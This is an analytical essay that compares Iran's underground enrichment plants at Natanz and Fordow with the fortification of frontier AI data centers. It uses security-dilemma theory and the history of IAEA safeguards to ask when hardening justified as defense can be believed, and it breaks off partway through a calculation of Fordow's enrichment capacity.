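# Hardening justified as defense: Iran's buried enrichment plants and the protection of AI data centers

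## Why protection and preparation look alike

Hardening means making a site harder to damage or to enter. Governments bury command posts, pour concrete over missile silos and post guards at power stations, and usually give defense as the reason. The best-known recent dispute over that reason concerns Iran, which put one uranium enrichment plant underground at Natanz and another inside a mountain at Fordow, and told international inspectors that it was protecting them from attack. The fear was reasonable, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb, and the rock that protects a fuel plant would protect a weapons program just as well.

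A buried enrichment plant is safer from attack whether the attack is unprovoked or a response to its owner starting to make weapons, and no engineer can design it to resist only the first kind. An outsider can tell from satellite photographs of the tunnels that somebody expected bombs, but not what the owner would do once bombs could no longer reach the plant.

The same difficulty may arise with the data centers where companies train the most capable AI systems. Their owners, and the governments behind them, can cite thieves, terrorists and drones as reasons to fortify the buildings. A rival state might accept these reasons and still worry that it could no longer stop the AI project.

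### Forms of hardening

The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) defines a hardened structure as one deliberately strengthened against bombs and other kinetic weapons. It classes an underground structure as deep if at least 20 meters of soil or rock cover the roof of the working space, and as shallow if the cover is thinner. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hard or buried targets in the territory of potential adversaries. The council estimated that about a fifth had a major strategic function, such as national command or the production of weapons of mass destruction. Many of the rest were shallow bunkers that supported artillery or missile launchers. Burial alone is therefore a weak sign of a nuclear program, though it is a better sign that a government expects war.

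Burial and concrete absorb a blast, but they do not hide a site or cover everything it needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons*, special forces or precision-guided bombs might defeat a deep structure by attacking its power supply, ventilation and exits. Dispersal spreads equipment over several places so that no single raid destroys all of it, but each extra place is one more for a rival to find and for inspectors to visit. Concealment protects a site only until somebody finds it. It is also the only form of protection that an owner cannot combine with a full declaration to inspectors, so a hidden plant raises a suspicion that a plant under a known mountain need not raise. Air defense shoots at incoming aircraft and missiles. Access control (fences, guards, locks, background checks on staff) stops thieves and saboteurs, but an owner can also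 use it to keep inspectors out.

Passive defense protects sites without using weapons, through burial, concealment, dispersal and spare facilities. Iran set up its National Passive Defense Organization in October 2003, after the American-led invasion of Iraq, perhaps from fear of being next, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Passive Defense Organization*. The organization designs, hardens and guards nuclear sites, but its duties also cover food supply, telecommunications, finance and transport, and its early work drew on the experience of the Iran–Iraq War. A body with these duties would have wanted to protect an ordinary fuel plant, though the European Union sanctioned it in 2010 for its ties to the nuclear program. The same methods protect weapons equally well. In November 2025 the organization's head, Gholamreza Jalali, credited two decades of hardening for the survival of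 Iran's underground missile sites in that June's war, according to Iran International's *Iran passive defense chief says underground missile sites largely intact* (2025). Jalali had good reason to play down the damage, but he said plainly that the protective effort gave missiles priority.

Hardening can also be modest. TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* (2026) describes Pentagon guidance on protecting critical infrastructure from drones, aimed mainly at civilian sites, from power plants to sports stadiums. The guidance recommends netting and tensioned cables, with concrete walls or hardened roofs for critical systems, and describes hardening as selective obstacles rather than the enclosure of a whole facility. Nets can stop a small drone but not a 2,000-pound bomb. Eighty meters of rock would also stop the drone, but nobody digs that deep to stop drones.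 The form of hardening an owner chooses is therefore a clue to the attacker they have in mind.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack. Each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle," and it can begin even if no group wants conquest.

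Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less secure, is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid a rival's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies.

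Much of Jervis's argument concerns what a state suffers if it holds back while the other side does not. A state that could not survive a surprise attack has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger, while one that could survive can wait and see. A state can therefore sometimes benefit when its rival is less vulnerable. Jervis cites some American defense analysts who argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a less vulnerable opponent could be calmer. Jervis also notes that the United States would lose some of its power to coerce, and that the Soviet Union might use its protection as a shield for hostile acts. Nearly every later dispute over a buried site depends on how observers weigh the benefit of a calmer opponent against these risks.

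Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether the measures that protect a state also equip it to attack. If protective measures look different from aggressive ones, peaceful states can recognize one another and get warning when a state starts to buy aggressive ones. Forts are his clearest example of a defensive measure, since they cannot advance into anyone's territory. A state with only a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army would threaten few people.

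He then points out the difficulties himself. Criminals wear bulletproof vests, and so do policemen. Hitler built a line of forts, as France had done with the Maginot Line. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once the German forts were built, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany and would change their foreign policies accordingly. The forts, though fixed in place, helped an expansionist policy by taking away France's means of responding to it.

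Concrete can protect either a missile or a city, and Jervis classifies the protection by what it allows the owner to do next. He considers the hardening of nuclear missile silos purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier, but he counts shelters and other defenses for cities as mainly offensive. Under mutual deterrence, each side's population is a hostage for its good behavior, so a government that gets its people out of danger can threaten others at less risk.

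A buried enrichment plant is hard to place under that test. Where defense has the advantage but nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, Jervis expects a real but moderate security dilemma, because states can respond slowly and with restraint. He thinks this combination fits most periods of history. His optimism rests on the fact that two neighbors can both be hard to invade at the same time, so each can strengthen its defenses without making the other much less secure. But protecting a plant that might produce a new weapon does nothing to make the neighbor harder to attack, and the neighbor is worse off if the plant produces the weapon.

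### Enrichment plants and AI data centers

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outward. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and uranium enriched to about 90 percent is suitable for weapons. Most of the work comes early. By the standard measure of separation effort, uranium at 4.5 percent has already had roughly two thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and uranium at 20 percent has had roughly nine tenths. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material if a state decides to do so and rearranges some of the piping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guards against this through a system of declarations and inspections called safeguards. States declare their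 nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. An older rule let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material first entered a new plant to give the agency the plant's design. The stricter version, Modified Code 3.1, requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. Routine inspections cover only what a state has declared, so the system is weakest at detecting secret plants.

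An AI data center is a target for other reasons. Developers train frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, on very large numbers of specialized chips in a few buildings. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever copies the file has the model without paying for the training. A thief need not damage anything, and the owner may not notice the theft. A saboteur would attack the chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, or the power supply, since a site that draws as much electricity as a city depends on substations and cooling equipment that stand in the open. Concrete protects chips from a drone or a truck bomb but does very little for weights, which a thief would more likely take over a network or through an employee.

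### Two effects on a rival

Hardening a site affects a rival in two ways that arguments about Iran, and lately about AI, often conflate. It gives the rival evidence about the builder's intentions. Whatever the builder intends, it also weakens the rival's strike option, meaning its practical ability to disable the site by force or sabotage.

Take the evidence. A fact shifts an observer's odds between two explanations according to how much better one explanation predicts it:

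odds of a weapons plan after = odds before × P(hardens, given a weapons plan) ÷ P(hardens, given a peaceful plan)

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer puts the chance of a weapons plan at 20 percent and thinks a builder with such a plan would bury the plant 95 times in 100. If the country faces a real threat of air raids, a peaceful builder would often bury the plant too, say 80 times in 100, and seeing a buried plant raises the observer's estimate only to about 23 percent. If nobody threatens the country and a peaceful builder would bury the plant only 10 times in 100, the estimate rises to about 70 percent. A real and serious threat therefore makes burial much weaker evidence of a weapons plan, but burial is evidence of innocence only if peaceful builders bury their plants more often than dishonest ones do.

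Montgomery (2006) concludes in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, every state adopts defensive measures, so they reveal little about any state's motives. He also concludes that a state that wants to reassure others must then make large concessions. For a buried plant, the obvious concession is access for inspectors.

A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that others know it too, so it may take an objection to its defenses as a sign of hostility. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson at the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. When the idea came up that the treaty threatened anyone, Acheson replied with a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An Iranian official could have said the same, just as sincerely, about anyone who complained about a tunnel.

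Let *p* be the chance that the owner will one day use the plant to make a bomb, and *q* the chance that a strike by a rival would then stop it. The rival's remaining risk is *p* × (1 − *q*). If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 90 percent, that risk is 1 percent. If burial cuts *q* to 30 percent, the risk rises to 7 percent, even though the owner's intentions have not changed. For the rival to see the risk as 1 percent again, it would have to become convinced that *p* was only about 1.4 percent.

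An honest explanation can lower *p* somewhat, but it has no effect on *q*. *p* also covers more than the present government's plans. Jervis lists leaders' inability to bind themselves or their successors among the basic obstacles to cooperation, because minds change, new people take power, and new opportunities appear. A minister's truthful explanation of a tunnel does not bind whoever controls it a decade later.

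Before Iran's plants became public, the United States was already worried about losing the option to strike buried sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the Defense Department told Congress in a July 2001 report that, under its current plans, American forces would not be able to threaten all known or suspected hard and deeply buried targets, especially the deep ones. In 2005 the National Research Council judged that even the existing nuclear arsenal could not physically destroy some of the more important sites. Burial still rarely makes a site completely immune, since a mountain does not protect its power lines. Usually it means that a strike must be larger and is less certain to succeed, which gives a rival already considering an attack a reason to carry it out before the digging ends.

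A builder can reasonably reply that no state owes its enemies an easy target, and that a government that feels safe may want a bomb less than one that expects regular raids. In that case, burial lowers *p* as well as *q*. American analysts once made this argument for hardened Soviet missiles. It is weaker for enrichment plants, because the missiles already existed and protecting them preserved a balance that both sides knew. It is stronger for AI data centers than for Iran's plants in one respect, since Iran had promised the IAEA access to its nuclear work and no comparable treaty covers AI. Some strategists nonetheless want stability to depend on the ability to strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a March 2025 proposal, states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by keeping the ability to sabotage its projects. On that view, a fortified data center is a problem even if everybody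 believes the owner's reasons for fortifying it.

### Five questions for each case

Whether to believe a stated reason for hardening a site, and whether believing it is enough, depends on facts about the site. But the same five questions apply to an enrichment hall, a suspicious tunnel and a data center.

1. **Was the threat real?** Past raids, open threats and a rival with the right aircraft all make it more likely that a peaceful builder would have hardened the site. A threat that the builder invented or greatly exaggerated counts heavily against the stated reason.

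2. **Does the threat explain the design?** Depth, size and location should fit the danger that the builder names. Governments have long reasoned this way from excess. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, the British prime minister answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked what the further arms were for. Chamberlain was right, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong, because states underestimate how much they frighten others and so see no honest reason for the other side's precautions.

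3. **Did the builder declare the site before others found it?** Secrecy has a protective use, as any owner of a hidden site will point out. It also happens to be what a weapons program needs. A declaration made in good time costs a peaceful builder some safety and costs a dishonest one the whole plan, so it separates them better than concrete does. A declaration that follows discovery separates them hardly at all.

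4. **Could outsiders look inside?** Jervis thought that inspection could ease the dilemma between sides that were ready to cooperate. It cannot guarantee that a state will never turn aggressive, but it relieves immediate fears and gives warning. For a deep site the warning is worth less than usual, since a rival who learns of a change may have no good way to act on it.

5. **What did rivals conclude, and what did they do?** The conclusion and the action can come apart. A rival may find the explanation plausible and bomb the site anyway, because it fears losing the chance, or it may be sure that the builder is lying and do nothing, because the strike would cost too much or would probably fail.

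## Natanz: enrichment halls built below ground

Iran did most of its uranium enrichment at Natanz, on a desert plain about 220 kilometers south of Tehran. The main plant consists of two halls under concrete and earth, which together have room for about 50,000 centrifuges. A smaller pilot plant, where engineers tested new machines, was mostly in a building above ground.

### Exposure in 2002

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, made the site public in August 2002. Iran had covertly moved its centrifuge research and assembly there from a Tehran workshop that same year, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. In September the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president whether press reports of a large underground plant were true. The vice president described Iran's plans for nuclear fuel and agreed to a visit in October, which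 was delayed until February 2003. Iran did not declare the two Natanz plants until that visit, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Before the visit, the US State Department had called Natanz clandestine, and Iran had replied that the IAEA knew all about it, the Acronym Institute reported.

Iran had a legal argument for its silence because the older 180-day rule applied to it until 26 February 2003, and no uranium had gone into the plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) accepted that late disclosure broke no treaty commitment if Iran was telling the truth about the uranium. Inspectors doubted this and asked how Iran could have developed working centrifuges without testing them on uranium. Iranian officials said they had used simulations and tests with inert gas. The agency also found that Iran had failed to report uranium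 it imported in 1991. Later in 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the Tehran workshop.

Iran gave a different reason for the secrecy than for the burial. Officials told reporters that American sanctions and European restrictions had forced them to buy and build in secret, even for a peaceful program. That may explain the hidden purchases, but not why Iran told the IAEA nothing about the building. In a 2005 speech excerpted in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, Hassan Rouhani, then about to step down as Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, told senior officials that the government could have avoided trouble abroad by being more open from the start. Iran declared Natanz before the plant opened, but only after others had found it, so the declaration did little to show good faith.

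### The halls and the stated reason

Satellite photographs clearly showed the construction. According to *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran* (Brannan and Albright, 2006), workers dug a hole almost 25 meters deep, built the halls at the bottom and covered them with soil, a gray layer that looked like cement, concrete slabs and more earth. Each hall measured roughly 160 by 170 meters, and the roofs were about eight meters below the surface. Iranian officials said the plant was more than 18 meters underground, presumably measuring to the floor. Natanz is a shallow site by the National Research Council's definition.

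Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, judged that Iran had most likely put the plant underground to withstand air attack. They also thought that the shape of the vehicle tunnel would keep a bomb or glide bomb from flying straight in. In March 2005 President Mohammad Khatami took some 30 journalists through the site, past anti-aircraft guns, and Iran gave the same reason, saying that the threat of an American or Israeli airstrike had forced it to build underground (Fox News, *Iran's President Gives Reporters Tour of Nuke Plant*). The analysts and Iran therefore agreed that the burial was for protection, and the dispute was over what Iran meant to do inside the plant.

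The size of the plant supported Iran's account. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that a full Natanz could deliver up to 250,000 separative work units (SWU), the measure of enrichment capacity, per year. The reactors Iran planned, with a combined capacity of 6,000 megawatts, would have needed about 600,000, so Natanz could have met some 40 percent of that demand. Making enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons a year takes only about 10,000 SWU, so a weapons program alone would not need a plant this large. But the owner of such a plant could set aside a twenty-fifth of its capacity for weapons, and the factories that equip it could also equip a small secret plant. Albright and Faragasso (2025), in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, claimed that in the early 2000s Iran had planned for Natanz to make low-enriched uranium that a hidden plant at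 Fordow would enrich to weapons grade.

The depth of the Natanz halls matched the threat Iran cited. Eight meters of cover protects against an ordinary air raid, but a builder trying to withstand the heaviest American bombs would have dug deeper, as Iran later did at Fordow.

### Was the threat real?

Iran had good grounds to expect an air raid. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. The reactor stood above ground, and IAEA safeguards had not protected it. Iraqi air strikes then damaged Iran's own unfinished power reactor at Bushehr between 1984 and 1988, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. In March 2006 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, cited both attacks at a panel in Berlin. He said the UN had condemned such strikes, but that to the United States and Israel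 its documents were now "just pieces of paper," Dawn reported.

At the time of Khatami's tour, the defense analyst Ian Kemp thought burying the halls was justified and pointed to the 2003 American campaign in Iraq (RFE/RL, 2005). That war cannot have prompted the digging, because satellite images show the halls under construction in September 2002, but the earlier attacks on the Osirak and Bushehr reactors could have. Those attacks made burial a normal choice even for a peaceful builder in Iran's position, so it is a weak sign of a weapons plan.

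The threats of the 2000s are harder to use in Iran's favor, since American and Israeli officials were threatening Iran largely because of its nuclear program. Threats led to more protection and protection led to more threats, as in Herz's vicious circle. Soltanieh made matters worse in Berlin by saying that bombing would be useless because Iran could restart enrichment anywhere in the country. He probably meant to discourage an attack. Albright and Hinderstein had already warned in 2003 that if someone bombed Natanz, Iran could fairly quickly build a small plant that would be extremely hard to find.

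### The 2007 suspension of Modified Code 3.1

In February 2003, after Natanz was exposed, Iran accepted a stricter reporting rule, Modified Code 3.1. On 29 March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The journalist Gareth Porter, a critic of American policy on Iran, made the case for a defensive motive in Common Dreams (2009). The United States had sent a second aircraft carrier group to the Gulf, and one of Vice President Cheney's advisers had reportedly told a foreign diplomat that an attack in 2007 was "a real possibility." On 27 March, two days before Iran's letter, the US Navy began a large exercise off Iran with both carriers and about 100 aircraft.

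On 3 April Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician in a party allied with the government, said the Americans might misuse information about Iran's nuclear sites. "We should not volunteer information regarding our nuclear sites," he said. Porter took him to mean that design information would help air forces plan a raid.

Taraghi's fear was reasonable, but he did not speak for the officials who wrote the letter, and they had another motive. On 24 March the UN Security Council had tightened sanctions on Iran, and the government presented its reduced cooperation as an answer to that vote. The suspension also did nothing to protect Natanz, because the IAEA had held preliminary design information on the plant since May 2003 and anyone could buy photographs of it. Only plants that Iran had not yet declared gained any protection, and those were the plants other governments feared. Iran told the agency about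 one of them, Fordow, in 2009.

The IAEA never accepted that Iran could withdraw from the rule on its own. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the agency wrote that Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not applying the rule, and that without early notice inspectors could be less confident that Iran was not building other plants. Iran may really have feared giving away targets, but it gave up the best evidence of that fear by withholding notice.

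### What inspectors could check

Inspectors had access to Natanz even though its enrichment halls were underground. They first entered in February 2003, and after Iran began enriching in the main plant in February 2007 they monitored it with seals, cameras and regular visits. By November 2009 they had also made 31 unannounced inspections. That month they reported that 3,936 centrifuges were enriching uranium and that Iran had installed another 4,756. The most enriched particles in their samples contained 4.4 percent uranium-235, under Iran's declared limit of 5 percent.

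Inspectors also weighed the material. In the year to the end of October 2009, 10,412 kilograms of uranium gas went into the centrifuges and 9,894 kilograms came out as enriched product and waste. Most of the missing 518 kilograms was gas still in the equipment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency judged the gap to be "not inconsistent" with the plant's design. If Iran had diverted a large amount or enriched it further, the accounts or the samples would probably have shown it.

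In June 2007 ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that Iran had diverted no declared material, but that the agency knew less and less about other parts of the program. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and without it they could not rule out secret sites. In a November 2007 estimate, reprinted in MCIS CNS's *Documents Relating to Iran (Islamic Republic of)* (2010), American intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that if Iran made uranium for a bomb, it would probably do so at covert sites rather than declared ones like Natanz, where the IAEA had cameras.

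Soltanieh emphasized this record in an interview with Crail in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, saying that cameras ran around the clock, inspectors came almost every week and nobody had any open question about enrichment. He was broadly right about the declared plants, but in 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Outsiders could still look inside Natanz until June 2025, and they had figures to check their suspicions against.

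### Attacks that went around the roof

Iran's enemies damaged the underground halls twice before anyone bombed them. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, infected the centrifuges' control systems and damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges, according to TRT World's *Why is Iran’s Natanz nuclear facility repeatedly targetted by Israel?*. That was about one in nine of the machines inspectors had counted in November 2009. Most observers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

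On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground plant and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Nearly four years later Mohammad Javad Zarif, by then an Iranian vice president, acknowledged that Israel had supplied the enrichment program with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. His remarks also confirmed details Israeli media had published about the 2021 attack.

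Earth and concrete did not protect the plant from either attack, because a centrifuge hall needs software, electricity and spare parts from outside. Depth protects against bombs, but guarding against sabotage requires checking suppliers and staff, isolating the control systems and protecting the power supply, whether or not the plant is buried.

The 2021 attack also made the program more dangerous. Rouhani, by then president, called the attack "nuclear terrorism" and announced that Iran was starting up more advanced centrifuges and enriching to 60 percent, according to JNS's *Iranian president*. In June 2021 a drone hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and in 2022 Iran moved the workshop's machines into one of the underground halls at Natanz. Burial was a sensible defense against that kind of attack. The IAEA told its members about the move, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran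 Moves Centrifuge-Parts Workshop Underground at Natanz, IAEA Says*, so outsiders still knew what was going into the halls.

### Bombs in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the surface part of the pilot plant, along with the substation, the main power building and the backup generators, according to the IAEA. Iran had been doing its most sensitive work at Natanz in that surface building, where it enriched uranium to 60 percent. The halls under the concrete mostly made uranium enriched to less than 5 percent.

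At first the IAEA saw no sign of a hit on the underground halls, though its head, Rafael Grossi, said the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges. Satellite images from 14 June showed two or three small craters above the halls. By 20 June Grossi had told the UN Security Council that ground-penetrating weapons appeared to have struck the main hall and done serious damage. Two days later American aircraft dropped at least two GBU-57s, the heaviest conventional penetrating bombs in the US arsenal, on the same halls and twelve on Fordow.

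Albright and Faragasso concluded that the plant, which had held more than 18,400 centrifuges underground, was probably destroyed. The IAEA described the halls as "extensively damaged," according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Both assessments rely on satellite images because no inspector has been inside. The eight meters of cover made damage harder to confirm and probably forced the attackers to use heavier weapons, but it did not protect the halls.

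The same uncertainty returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. On 2 March the IAEA said it had no indication that any nuclear site had been hit. It withdrew that statement a day later because new images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant (TRT World, 2026). The agency found no further damage to the plant itself.

Iran's rivals doubted from the start that Natanz had a peaceful purpose. The United States dismissed Khatami's tour as a "staged media event," and European governments, more cautious at first, moved toward the American view after learning how long Iran had kept the plant secret. Both pressed Iran to give up the plant, first in talks and later through sanctions, while sabotage slowed the work. Almost 23 years passed between the plant's exposure and the first bombs. Burial may have helped delay an attack, as did diplomacy and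 the inspectors' reports that no declared material was missing, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

Before June 2025, inspectors worked at Iran's nuclear sites almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Iran has since kept them out of every site that Israel and the United States bombed that month. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and aggression, according to JNS's *IAEA* (2026). Taraghi had made a similar argument in 2007, when the attack was only a threat. Grossi rejects the claim that his agency's data helped the attackers. By November 2026, the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of its declared uranium, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’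 towards inspections*.

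## Fordow: a plant inside a mountain, declared in 2009

Iran's second enrichment plant is in tunnels under a mountain about 20 kilometers north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army. Published estimates put it 60 to 90 meters underground, while the halls at Natanz have about eight meters of cover. Iran described the plant as a backup for Natanz. Its depth fits that description, but its small size and Iran's years of silence about it are harder to explain.

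### The letter and the announcement

On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. It cited its right to protect sensitive nuclear sites by means "such as utilization of passive defense systems." Iran gave few details and promised more "in an appropriate and due time," according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

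Four days later, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. Obama said its size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program." In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials told reporters that inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran tried to make weapons-grade uranium there, so a government that wanted the option would build another plant in secret. American and allied intelligence agencies had looked for one and had watched the site near Qom for several years. They became highly confident that it was an enrichment plant only in 2009, Crail reported.

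One of the officials said Iran had written to the IAEA because it had learned that its secret was out, but he could not say exactly when it found out. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) noted that he first said the Americans had "learned" this and later in the briefing said only "we believe." The widespread report that Iran confessed because it was about to be exposed therefore rests on an inference by American officials.

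Iran denied wrongdoing. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the rules required six months' notice before uranium gas entered a plant, and that Iran had given 18. "This should be appreciated, not condemned," he said. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said he was "shocked" by the reaction and that Iran could have kept the plant secret for another year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*.

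If so, it is unclear why Iran wrote when it did. Talks with the United States and five other powers were due on 1 October, and Iran may have been trying to put its record in order before then. On 22 September it also sent the IAEA design information on a planned reactor at Darkhovin, which the IAEA had first requested in December 2007. If Iran did not know that foreign agencies had found the plant, its letter deserves more credit than Western governments gave it. But the letter still came after those agencies had found the plant and, by Iran's own account, at least two years after construction began.

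### A "contingency" plant for Natanz

Iran gave its full explanation in a letter of 28 October. It wrote that the government had set up contingency centers for various organizations as threats of attack grew. Natanz was one of the threatened targets, so the Atomic Energy Organization asked the Passive Defense Organization for one of the centers, where enrichment could continue if Natanz were attacked. The Passive Defense Organization handed over Fordow in the second half of 2007, and work on the enrichment plant began then. Iran planned to start operating it in 2011.

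Iran faced a real threat of attack from Israel, which had raided Osirak and, in September 2007, bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) lists both raids and the persistent hints of an Israeli attack on Iran as grounds for Iranian worry. Salehi said the military base had surface-to-air missiles, and that Iran would otherwise have had to set up another air defense system, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iran Defends 'Rights' to Nuclear Program* (2009).

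An Iranian website that Barzashka and Oelrich quoted argued that Fordow, as a fortified second plant, also protected the shallower halls at Natanz, because an enemy would have less reason to bomb Natanz if doing so would not stop enrichment.

### When the work began

The IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. Governments had given the agency detailed design information that later matched what inspectors saw, and they said that design work on the plant had started in 2006. The plant is named after the village of Fordow to honor its many dead in the Iran–Iraq War. The village's website also gave 2006 as the start of construction, though Barzashka and Oelrich did not think it very trustworthy.

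The images alone do not prove that Iran lied. Iran said that it had taken over an existing center, and the tunnels could have been dug before anyone decided to put centrifuges in them. However, workers were already digging the tunnels in 2002, and the Passive Defense Organization dates from October 2003, so it must have acquired them from somebody else.

In *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (2009), Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argued that if Iran meant Fordow for enrichment from 2002, it probably made that decision before the exile group exposed Natanz in August of that year. In that case, Iran could not have been reacting to threats against a plant it thought was still secret. This is a strong objection to the account in Iran's letter, but a weaker one to the idea that Iran feared air raids in general, because Iran had buried Natanz before anyone publicly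 threatened it.

Iran's letter put the plant's start in the second half of 2007, which was also convenient because Iran had suspended Modified Code 3.1, the rule requiring early notice, in March of that year. Joshua Pollack made this connection in *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and wrote that nobody believed Iran's date.

Much stronger evidence emerged in 2018, when Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, matched a photograph in the archive to the support buildings at Fordow and dated it to 2004 or earlier. Tunnel drawings from the archive match the entrances in satellite images. A 2002 table from the Amad Plan, Iran's secret nuclear weapons program of that period, lists an enrichment plant scheduled for construction from September 2001 to March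 2004, with progress at zero percent. If these documents are genuine, as most Western specialists accept, Iran planned an enrichment plant at Fordow years before 2007.

### Late notice

Iran breached its safeguards obligations by failing to report the plant in time. The IAEA had never accepted Iran's 2007 suspension of the early-notice rule, so in its view Iran still owed early notice of any new plant, even if it had decided to build Fordow only in the second half of 2007, as it claimed. The disputed dates therefore mattered a great deal for Iran's credibility but not for the finding. American officials argued that Iran had broken the rule even by its own interpretation, because construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the rule.

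No safeguards rule forbade Iran to build under a mountain or beside a military base. The IAEA did not object to the plant's depth, so Iran's mention of passive defense answered a complaint the agency had not made. Since 2006, UN Security Council resolutions had demanded that Iran stop all enrichment work, whether or not it was underground. The United States said the new plant also violated these resolutions, which Iran rejected as contrary to its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

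Depth makes late notice more serious. Under Modified Code 3.1, other governments would have learned of Fordow when it was still a plan or an empty tunnel, with years to negotiate, inspect or threaten. Under the older rule, they could have learned of it only 180 days before uranium arrived, after workers had finished digging. The rock would have protected the plant equally well if everyone had known about it. Iran also protected the plant by keeping it secret, which was incompatible with the inspection system.

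The agency also wrote that Iran's declaration "reduces the level of confidence in the absence of other nuclear facilities." Inspectors' confidence that Iran had no secret plants had depended partly on not having found any, and Iran had now shown that it could hide one from them for years. Iran replied that it had no other undeclared nuclear sites in operation or under construction. On 6 November the agency asked more broadly whether Iran had decided to build any. Its board repeated the request later that month and called on Iran to suspend enrichment. On 29 November Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants.

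### How much uranium the plant could make

Inspectors first visited on 26 and 27 October 2009. They found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with space for 16 cascades, groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps. The cascades would hold about 3,000 centrifuges in total, and none had arrived. Iran planned to install the IR-1, the old design it ran at Natanz, but said it could switch to better models later.

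At the Pittsburgh briefing, an official said this was too few machines to make commercial sense but "the right size" for "a bomb or two a year." He did not show the calculation. The analysts David Albright and Paul Brannan supplied one in Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*. It follows a simple formula:

weapons-grade uranium per year = centrifuges × output per centrifuge ÷ work needed per kilogram

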